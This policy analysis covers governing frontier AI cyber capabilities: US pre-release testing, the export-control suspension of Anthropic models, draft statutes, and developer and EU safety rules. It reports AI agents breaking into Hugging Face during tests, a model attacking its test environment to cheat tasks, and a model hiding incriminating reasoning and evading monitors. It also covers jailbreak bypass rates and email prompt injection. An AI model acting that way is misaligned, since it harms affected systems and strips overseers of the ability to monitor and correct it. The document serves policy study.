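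Filtering is still useful in open releases because it is one of the few measures that stay with a model after people download it, and developers cannot recall published weights. Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid publishing weights that would raise the upper limit of cyber ability, and it reported that its released model scored below DeepSeek's. But attackers can use DeepSeek's model instead, so filtering by one developer does little unless its competitors also filter. In October, China proposed export controls that would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find vulnerabilities automatically, InternetUA reports. If such rules covered open-weight models, they could put the same pressure on every Chinese developer.

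## Should governments test models before release and be able to block them?

Testing a model before release costs a government little and shows it what capabilities attackers may soon have. Blocking a release is a much bigger step because it also keeps the model from defenders and gives officials leverage over the companies they oversee. In the summer of 2026, the United States set up voluntary tests and, ten days later, issued an export-control order that made Anthropic's two strongest models unavailable for almost three weeks. The experience supports government testing and suggests that a power to block should come from a law written for that purpose that requires written reasons, time limits and a hearing.

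### The order of 2 June

President Trump's executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, deals with testing in section 3. (Other sections cover network defence and prosecutions.) The process has four steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark, a secret way of measuring models' cyber abilities, and set a threshold.
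2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building passes the threshold. The director of the NSA decides after consulting other officials, and a model that passes becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to that model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to protect essential services.

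Developers can decline all of this, and officials cannot use section 3 as authority to require a licence or approval for a new model. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that in May the White House was considering a formal review of every new model, while some officials wanted the government to get first access without being able to block a release. The order follows the approach those officials wanted.

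An earlier draft gave the government 90 days of access. Trump declined to sign it because he feared it would stifle innovation, then signed the 30-day version less than two weeks later. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine found no other substantive difference between the two.

The length of the government-only access period matters because trusted partners must wait until it ends, which shortens the defenders' head start. If attackers get a comparable model 180 days after a developer finishes its own, 30 days of government-only access would use a sixth of that time, and 90 days would use half. The government could make up for the delay by sharing the flaws it finds, but Section 3 does not require it to, and the NSA has a reason to keep some flaws secret because they are useful for gathering intelligence.

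### An unpublished framework

The agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary process, which the order calls a framework. On 3 August a White House official said the agencies had met the deadline, but the official would not describe the framework's contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the official also gave no details of how the government would measure models or report the results.

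The next day officials discussed the framework with invited companies. They planned to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that they also told the companies they would hold a public event in August to promote it. On 10 September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the text. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed basic points that outsiders could not settle, including which models the framework covers and whether developers may still share models with foreign governments.

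There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew the tasks could train a model to score below the threshold, and the tasks might reveal how the NSA attacks networks. These reasons do not apply to the rest of the framework. The order classifies only the benchmarking process, so the White House could publish the timetable, the confidentiality rules and the criteria for trusted partners without revealing the tests.

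Secrecy could also weaken the programme. Semafor reported industry concern that firms that had not seen the framework would not volunteer for it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' fear that Washington is quietly choosing who gets a head start. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview, and a coalition from the left and the right wants the text published. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objects that outsiders cannot learn the criteria or the reasons for any result.

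Another problem is that the NSA both helps set the threshold and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that no outsider can catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for trusted partners. The centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and do not depend on AI developers for money. But they work under contract for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

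### Testers who already have access

CAISI was testing unreleased models before the order. In May 2026 it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By then it had completed about 40 evaluations, often of models whose developers had reduced or removed the safeguards, as Developments Today's *From Mocking Safety Tests to Rebuilding Them* reports. Testers need these versions because a model's refusal is little evidence of whether it could have carried out the request. Davis Wright Tremaine expects CAISI to play a meaningful part in reviews under the order because it has much of the government's technical expertise.

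Participation is incomplete. In late June the White House was still pressing Meta to sign up, according to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026). The public also sees only some of the results. In June officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. CAISI published its results on Kimi K3 later in the summer, so the pause either had ended or did not cover Chinese models.

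Britain's AISI has more than 100 technical specialists and publishes many of its results, but most of the models it wants to test are American. Britain's AI minister told Parliament on 12 October that the government had spent weeks in talks with developers and Washington to keep AISI's access to the most powerful models before release (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). By then AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The need for these talks shows how fragile AISI's access is, since it depends on the goodwill of the companies and, increasingly, of the US government.

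| | CAISI's agreements | AISI's access | Framework under the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary cooperation | Voluntary, on terms the government has not published |
| Main subjects | Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Cyber and other risks, safeguards | Cyber abilities |
| Who sees the results | The developer, sometimes the public | The developer, often the public | Developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
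| Power to block release | None | None | None |

Even a well-run test before release goes out of date when the model or scaffold changes. It also comes too late to prevent accidents during development. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The case that dominates the American debate took three weeks from release to return:

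- **9 June:** Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a restricted group.
- **12 June:** The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. Anthropic switched them off for everyone.
- **26 June:** The government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a limited set of US organisations.
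- **30 June:** After CAISI had tested new safeguards, the department lifted the order.
- **1 July:** Fable 5 returned worldwide.

The department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as sending it abroad. The order therefore covered foreigners in the United States as well as those abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

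CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that Commerce did not order a general shutdown. Its rule was aimed at foreigners, but it cut off Americans too because, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*, Anthropic had no way to verify its users' nationality. Separating users would have been harder still where a company's software sends requests to the model automatically, perhaps on behalf of staff in several countries. Even if Anthropic had been able to separate them, the rule would have left American criminals with access to the same model and the same way around its safeguards.

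### Was the order justified?

Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to the government, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

Anthropic called the finding narrow and said recalling models over such findings would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. It also said the government had given it no detailed written justification. Officials thought the finding proved there was a security problem. One told Politico that export controls were "a last resort" after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, backed the government at first and thought Anthropic could easily resolve the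 matter. An agreed scale for the severity of jailbreaks would have narrowed the dispute.

Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts sided with Anthropic in an open letter. They argued that its models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely so, that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind, and that the order took the best tools from defenders without a real risk to justify it. Their argument is strong for Fable 5 if other public models could do the same work, but weaker for Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself described as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws.

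To get the order lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, in Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI held that view of the old safeguards too, a test before the order might have led officials to ask for a fix while the models stayed online. Officials may have known more than they published, but outsiders can't check because officials never released their reasons.

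Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity, according to a letter by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, described in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Reporting misuse would help fill the gap in evidence about real attacks, but Anthropic accepted this duty to get its product back, and its competitors had no similar obligation.

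Much of the disruption fell on users. Anthropic said that Fable 5 had reached hundreds of millions of people. Its older model Opus 4.8 stayed available, but Greenberg Traurig warned that companies might have to check contracts, data rules and validation procedures before switching. Vetted defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks. Sobhan reports that a small group of American cybersecurity firms regained it first, while *Fable's Return and Fallout* refers to selected government organisations. Some users complained after 1 July that Fable 5 performed worse than before.

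### A request that OpenAI could hardly refuse

On 25 June, while Anthropic's models were still offline, news broke that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI complied the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and the process less than optimal. On 8 July the administration approved a broad launch.

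Accounts differ on whether companies' participation was voluntary. A White House official said it was and denied that the government approves releases, according to a CNBC report cited in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. CNBC's sources said that both Anthropic and OpenAI would now need explicit government approval for their partner lists. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, argues that the order on Anthropic served as a threat to every other developer. It contends that the administration built a licensing system from separate steps, weeks after an executive order that disclaimed one.

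The argument is convincing about GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned an open launch, and the government that made the request had just forced a competitor's product offline. Davis Wright Tremaine had warned that officials might use early access to impose "soft mandates". But both cases date from June, before the framework existed, so they are weaker evidence of how the government has treated models since August. Better evidence is hard to get while the framework stays secret.

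The main concern in the article is political abuse. A president could deny a model to a company he dislikes, or give one party's campaign early access as a "trusted partner" and refuse the other. Both examples are hypothetical, and the article says the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. The concern applies to any president, because an unwritten power has no terms that a court could enforce.

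### Blocking a model by statute

Two bills of July 2026 would replace improvised orders with a legal power. The more detailed is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives. Section 8 would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Help with making a cyber weapon can qualify if that help is not publicly available, and so can a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

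The procedure has two stages. The secretary can first issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent for that. This order lapses after at most 45 days. A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons, and it expires after 90 days unless the secretary renews it on a fresh finding. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office adds that the developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to federal court. Congress would receive a copy of every order.

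| | Voluntary testing | Export-control order of June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for acting | A developer takes part | A national security concern | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Whom it can cut off | Nobody | Foreign nationals, in practice everyone | Everyone, or chosen users and uses |
| Reasons | Unpublished criteria | No detailed written reasons, according to Anthropic | Written findings for a final order |
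| Time limit | Up to 30 days of early access | None announced | 45 days, then 90, renewable |
| Developer's remedy | Decline to take part | Negotiate | Hearing, then federal court |

Under these rules the June dispute would probably have gone differently. Officials would have had to describe the danger and the fix they wanted, and Anthropic could have offered its classifier during the notice period. Officials might also have failed to meet the threshold. Amazon had found a way to get a model to identify flaws and, in one case, demonstrate an exploit, which falls short of an imminent billion-dollar incident.

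It is unclear whether Anthropic's best argument, that other public models could do the same, would have succeeded. The bill covers help with a cyber weapon only if that help "is not publicly available", which favours Anthropic. But a separate exemption applies only to information available from a source other than an AI model of this broad type. Congress should settle which test applies, because capable models will often have several competitors with similar abilities.

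The high threshold protects developers from weak cases, but it leaves out the kind of crime that automation makes easier. If gangs used one model to extort $1 million each from 5,000 companies like Harrow Freight, the total would be $5 billion, yet no single attack would come near $1 billion. Unless a court treated the whole campaign as one incident, the secretary could not use the property damage as grounds to act. Most such crime would have to be dealt with by restricting accounts and repairing software.

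Time limits also protect developers less than they seem to. The order on Anthropic lasted 18 days, well within the first limit. A provisional order and one final order could together last 135 days, longer than the four months by which open-weight models trail the frontier on Epoch AI's combined index. A developer could win in court after its model had lost most of its lead. The hearing and the duty to lift an order once the developer fixes the problem therefore protect developers more than the expiry dates do.

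Another weakness is that section 8 would be the exclusive federal route for restricting a model only when the stated grounds are imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could apparently still use export controls again by giving a lesser reason, such as ordinary national security. Congress could close this gap by applying section 8's procedure to any federal order that withdraws a released model.

The other bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the department order them to do so. Fines for ignoring a shutdown order could reach $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's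 office, presents the bill as a replacement for the "awkward" use of export law against Anthropic and as a response to the Hugging Face break-in. In the break-in, the bill would have been most useful if OpenAI had been unable or unwilling to stop its agents.

The powers to test and block models would do little about an open-weight model after its release. The FRONTIER Act would extend an order to modified versions and to later models trained largely on the restricted model's outputs, but the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. It would not bind a stranger running a copy abroad. The case for testing before release is therefore strongest for open-weight models, because a mistaken release cannot be reversed.

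### How fast, and on whose judgement?

Supporters of executive power can answer much of this criticism by pointing out that a jailbreak can spread online in hours, while a hearing takes longer. The FRONTIER Act allows an order without notice when the risk is too imminent to allow for it, but requires the secretary to justify the order afterwards. Opponents of any blocking power can reply that officials will always call a risk imminent. Requiring officials to put that judgement in writing would not stop them, but it would let a court examine their reasons.

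Deciding quickly also requires people who can tell a serious finding from a minor one. In June officials acted on one company's discovery, and CAISI's review of the safeguards helped end the order. It would be better for CAISI or another technical agency to test the claim first, over a day or two, with the developer's staff available to help. Voluntary testing makes this possible, because testers who have already worked with a model can judge a new jailbreak much faster than testers new to the model. But a developer can refuse a voluntary test or release a model after a bad result, and only a law can prevent that.

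Some critics fear that even short delays help China. The risk analysis firm Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) argued on 30 June that limits on release could slow American innovation and help Chinese developers sell their models abroad. By then Sacks was also warning against restricting access, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). OpenAI's limited preview lasted 12 days, about a tenth of a four-month lead, which is a small loss if testers find something serious. Repeated or open-ended delays would do far more harm, and customers may avoid a supplier whose product can be withdrawn without warning, even if each interruption is short.

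### What allies stand to lose

European politicians saw that risk at once. The French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau said that a nation that depends on others for technology could be "unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said that British researchers, companies and hospitals had been using or testing the model that Washington switched off. Some European politicians called the American power to switch off models a "kill switch" and a reason to build their own systems. The European Commission had proposed measures for technological independence earlier that month, so the order strengthened a policy already under way.

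The US government replies that the strongest models could help Chinese or Russian military and intelligence agencies, and that it has to act on that risk before it has sorted friendly users from hostile ones. That may justify a broad order for a few days, but it is a poor reason to cut off hospitals and security teams in allied countries from the models for weeks, when the government could exempt organisations whose identity a developer has already checked.

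The order applied to any foreign national anywhere, so it also covered the British government's testers at AISI. Cutting them off would harm the United States as well, because AISI runs some of the hardest published cyber tests and worked with CAISI on Kimi K3 that summer. In October, it was still unclear whether foreign governments count as trusted partners under the framework. The US government could name allied testing institutes as partners and exempt them from any suspension, so they can keep testing a model while others decide whether it is safe to use.

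## What must AI developers do, by their own rules and by law?

Developers of the strongest models must assess serious risks, publish how they handle them and report serious incidents. They write most of the detailed rules themselves, in safety frameworks that name dangerous abilities and the steps to take when a model has them. California law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and under EU law a regulator can demand evidence and restrict a model. Neither law sets the level of hacking ability at which a developer must act, so much depends on the thresholds companies set themselves.

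### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber thresholds, and a model can reach each in either of two ways.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Tighter security for the model, safeguards against misuse before release, safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
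| Critical | Build working zero-day exploits of every severity for many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, which then apply during development as well as after release |

A model that could take over Harrow Freight's network might not reach even the High threshold, because the company is not a hardened target. It patches monthly and leaves passwords in files.

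OpenAI runs automated tests before each release and can add longer ones with outside experts. Its Safety Advisory Group then judges all the evidence together rather than relying on a single score. OpenAI first treated a model as having High cyber capability in February 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development.

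By 1 September OpenAI was convinced. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, the test of known browser flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen the answers in training, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra did well on these too, and found and used two zero-days in the process. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and, separately, went from an ordinary user's rights to full control of a hardened operating system.

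OpenAI released the model two days later, after judging that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. When testers tried to get round its refusals, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have an 83 per cent chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.915²⁰), so OpenAI also screens requests and monitors accounts.

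OpenAI also has to guard against attacks that nobody requested, like the Hugging Face break-in. To test for this, it gave Sol and Astra very hard tasks that they could cheat on by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at keeping incriminating material out of its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to. Astra, the first model at the Critical level, is therefore harder to monitor than Sol, though it seems less inclined to misbehave.

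### Did OpenAI follow its own rules?

The framework calls for OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a partial halt. The company paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August but continued smaller-scale training. It also began monitoring all of Astra's tool use, which takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Staff who cannot dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes are expected to pause the activity.

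This was arguably compliant, since OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical. One could also argue that a company should stop everything if it cannot rule out the danger, but the framework leaves that choice to OpenAI.

In April 2025 OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was under way. Four weeks after designating Astra as Critical, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for the new training practices. Changing practices faster than written rules is better than changing the rules faster than the practices, but it leaves outsiders without a fixed standard.

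The chief executive, or someone they name, makes the final decisions. OpenAI's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group and can act without it, while a board committee provides oversight. The people who do the assessments can also change. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

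Another clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI may do this only if it finds that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces it and stays more protective than the rival. Staying more protective is easy if the rival's model is open-weight and users can strip its safeguards, so the main limit in that case is the requirement not to meaningfully increase the overall risk.

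### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines its cyber threshold by uplift, which means a model reaches it by helping with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm. Google sets a lower alert threshold to give itself time to prepare. In November 2025, it reported that Gemini 3 Pro had passed the alert threshold but not reached the main one. Reaching the main threshold triggers stronger protection against model theft and a pre-release review of a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. Google itself can revise the framework.

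OpenAI and Google could classify the same model differently. If free models could already automate attacks on hardened targets, a new model with the same ability could still count as High at OpenAI but add too little harm to reach Google's threshold.

Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026, had no formal cyber threshold. Anthropic still tested Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities and withheld the model from the public in April. It wrote in the model's system card (the accompanying safety report) that the policy had not required this. Anthropic could therefore respond to a danger its policy did not cover, but outsiders had no written rule for judging when it should restrict a model or lift the restriction.

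Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors. The February version dropped a commitment to pause development unilaterally if safeguards fell behind. All three companies can therefore weaken their own rules, and a competitor's progress gives them a reason to do so.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. They must publish any material change to the framework, with their reasons, within 30 days. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and summarize for the state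 the risks from their internal use of models.

The duty to follow the framework makes a company's promises legally binding, but the company chooses which promises to include. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with SB 53 and EU law instead of designating its Preparedness Framework. The new document's top cyber tier repeats the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold almost word for word but omits the explicit instruction to halt development. OpenAI may continue development if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. California would probably find that harder to enforce than a plain duty to stop.

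The legal thresholds for damage are lower than the Preparedness Framework's. The framework covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both cover a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage.

Even so, few known cyberattacks would meet California's definition of a catastrophic risk. An attack qualifies only if the damage reaches the statutory level and the model either acts without meaningful human oversight or has evaded its developer's or user's control. The GTG-1002 espionage campaign doesn't qualify because people directed it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without direction, but the known damage was far too small. A gang that uses AI to extort companies like Harrow one after another meets neither requirement.

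Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most reportable incidents involve actual harm. An incident without harm can qualify if a model deceives its developer to get around controls and the deception materially raises catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face break-in began in a test of hacking skill rather than one designed to provoke deception, so OpenAI and the state could reasonably disagree about whether it qualified.

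New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law, but New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The shorter deadline would help other potential victims more if developers can send a first report before they know the cause.

### The EU's wider duties

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure, belongs in this group, whatever the developer's revenue. Since August 2025 the developers of these models have had to test them against adversarial attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

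A Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, explains how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but the duties apply whether or not a developer signs. The code names cyber offence as one of four risks that signatories must always assess. Its definition covers models that enable large, sophisticated attacks by making them more damaging or easier for newcomers to carry out. It therefore includes help for human attackers, which SB 53's cyber clause leaves out.

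Signatories set risk tiers, decide in advance what risk is acceptable and send the EU AI Office a report on each model. OpenAI commits to considering every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models, and to updating it sooner if a serious incident or further training undermines the original judgement. Repeated review is useful for cyber risk because a new scaffold can make an old model more dangerous.

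| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties above $500 million in revenue | Large developers, on similar terms | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Cyber harm | Mass-casualty or billion-dollar attacks by unsupervised models | Similar to SB 53 | Large-scale attacks that a model enables, with or without people |
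| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU could fine a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue up to $600 million. A single $1 million penalty in California would be less than half an hour of that developer's revenue, so SB 53 relies more on publicity than on fines.

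The AI Office has had its enforcement powers since August 2026. Riegler and colleagues explain that the European Commission can use the office to request information, evaluate a model, demand access for that evaluation and, if necessary, restrict the model's availability. These powers are stronger than those of testers in Britain or under the voluntary US framework, who need the developer's cooperation. But a restriction applies only in the EU, so it could keep a model from European hospitals while a gang elsewhere continued to use it.

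Csernatoni and Pawlak object more broadly that EU rules assume human operators and software that stays the same. An agent with access to a company's email can follow a malicious instruction hidden in a message, and testing before release can't cover every such message. They want organisations that use agents to limit the agents' permissions, log their actions and supervise them as they run.

They also doubt that Europe can rely on American developers' safeguards. In February 2026 the US defense secretary demanded unrestricted military access to Claude and threatened to end a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous lethal targeting or domestic mass surveillance. The dispute shows that a government, like a competitor, can pressure a company to relax its rules, although it did not concern cyber safeguards.

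### Who answers for the scaffold?

Suppose a small firm builds a scaffold that lets someone else's open-weight model break into networks it could not break into alone, and the model's developer never tested the two together. European law does not make clear who should have tested them.

Several EU laws already tie responsibility to control. Under the AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its legal provider. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer must check the components it builds into a product, including free software. Riegler and colleagues argue that the same principle should apply to whoever assembles the scaffold, because that party shapes what the system can do and is best placed to foresee it.

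The existing categories fit scaffold developers badly. The Commission's guidance treats someone who modifies a general-purpose model as its provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute, or about 3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model trained with 10²⁵. A scaffold uses no training compute, however much it adds to the model's abilities, so building one doesn't meet this test. Other duties begin when a company puts a system on the market or into service, so they may not apply to a firm that uses its scaffold only in its own tests.

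Riegler and colleagues propose a narrow duty to measure the whole system properly. It would apply to evaluators, integrators and others who report or rely on figures for what a system can do. They accept that attackers would ignore it. The duty would not have stopped criminals from using ARTEX, and might not even have covered the engineer who published the tool.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes a broader rule, under which governments would require developers, companies that host models, companies that serve AI applications to users, and users to secure the systems they control. This would cover a firm that sells an attack-testing service, but it is less clear who would be responsible for free code that strangers download. A heavy duty on the volunteers who write it could discourage them from publishing tools that defenders need. A reasonable compromise would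 put testing duties on those who sell or host a scaffold and hold people who write free code liable only if they knowingly help criminals.

Any such duty needs a sound measure of danger. Riegler and colleagues ran 225 attempts to bypass the safeguards of each of two older models. An automated judge counted 40 per cent of the attempts on Claude Sonnet 4 as successes, but a human reader found no usable harmful content in any of them. For GPT-4o, the figures were 61 per cent from the automated judge and 46 per cent from the human reader. A rule that rejected every model above 30 per cent on the automated score would have banned both. The zero for Claude is less certain than the large gap between the models. Only one person read the responses, and automated graders using a looser definition of harm that gave credit for partial compliance put Claude between 2 and 12 per cent.

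Anthropic and its Glasswing partners are drafting a scale that avoids part of this problem. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale rates each method of bypassing a model's safeguards from 0 to 4, based on how much ability it unlocks, how broadly it works, how easily attackers could use it and how easily they could discover it. A method scores 0 if a public tool in an equivalent scaffold can do the same within a reasonable time. A scale that developers write for their own products still needs an independent body to maintain it.

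### After the weights are public

The AI Act exempts many open-source models from some paperwork, but not those with systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce it, and the AI Office can order them to withdraw a model from the EU market. Withdrawing an open-weight model would not delete the copies that people had already downloaded.

The rule on modifications offers little help here, because retraining a model to remove its refusals takes a tiny fraction of the original compute, far below the one-third threshold. In California, a company with revenue below $500 million could publish a powerful open-weight model without the main duties that apply to large developers. The revenue test sensibly spares small firms expense, but revenue is a poor guide to how much damage a downloadable model can do.

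The law has most effect before release. A developer's tests set only a lower limit on what a model can do, because someone with a better scaffold may get more out of it. OpenAI treats its own one-time tests as a lower limit. If the estimate proves too low, the developer of a closed model can tighten safeguards after release, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot. Riegler and colleagues therefore want more thorough testing before an open release, by independent testers with enough money to try harder than the developer did.

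After an open-weight model is released, lawmakers can next act through the companies that host it, which can monitor how customers use the model and close their accounts. OpenAI's proposal to regulate these hosts would cover customers who rent a model, but not attackers who run one on their own hardware. OpenAI sells closed models that compete with these services, so lawmakers should check whether the rules would cost hosts more than they cost OpenAI.

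### Amodei's proposal and the charge of capture

Much of this law deals with models on release, while the Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers internal use in only some cases. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law that would apply earlier in development. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his proposal a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

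Axios reported in December that David Sacks, who had at first backed the June order against Anthropic's models, called the plan "regulatory capture". The term means rules that serve the companies they are meant to control, often by keeping out competitors.

Amodei has good evidence that harm can begin before release. It is harder to show that the law would achieve more than companies already do voluntarily. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that evaluators from four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would work inside the company. The programme has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This suggests embedding outside evaluators is practical for a large developer. The case for requiring it by law rests on companies that would refuse, or would end the arrangement when the findings became awkward.

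The waiting period needs a stronger defence. Open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months on Epoch AI's combined index, so a wait of 60 to 90 days equals half to three-quarters of that lead. Developers would lose less than the full period, because the wait would not delay a finished model's release and they could keep working without the model's help. Amodei would still have to show that foreign competitors would accept a similar limit, or that the time gained for safety work is worth losing part of the lead.

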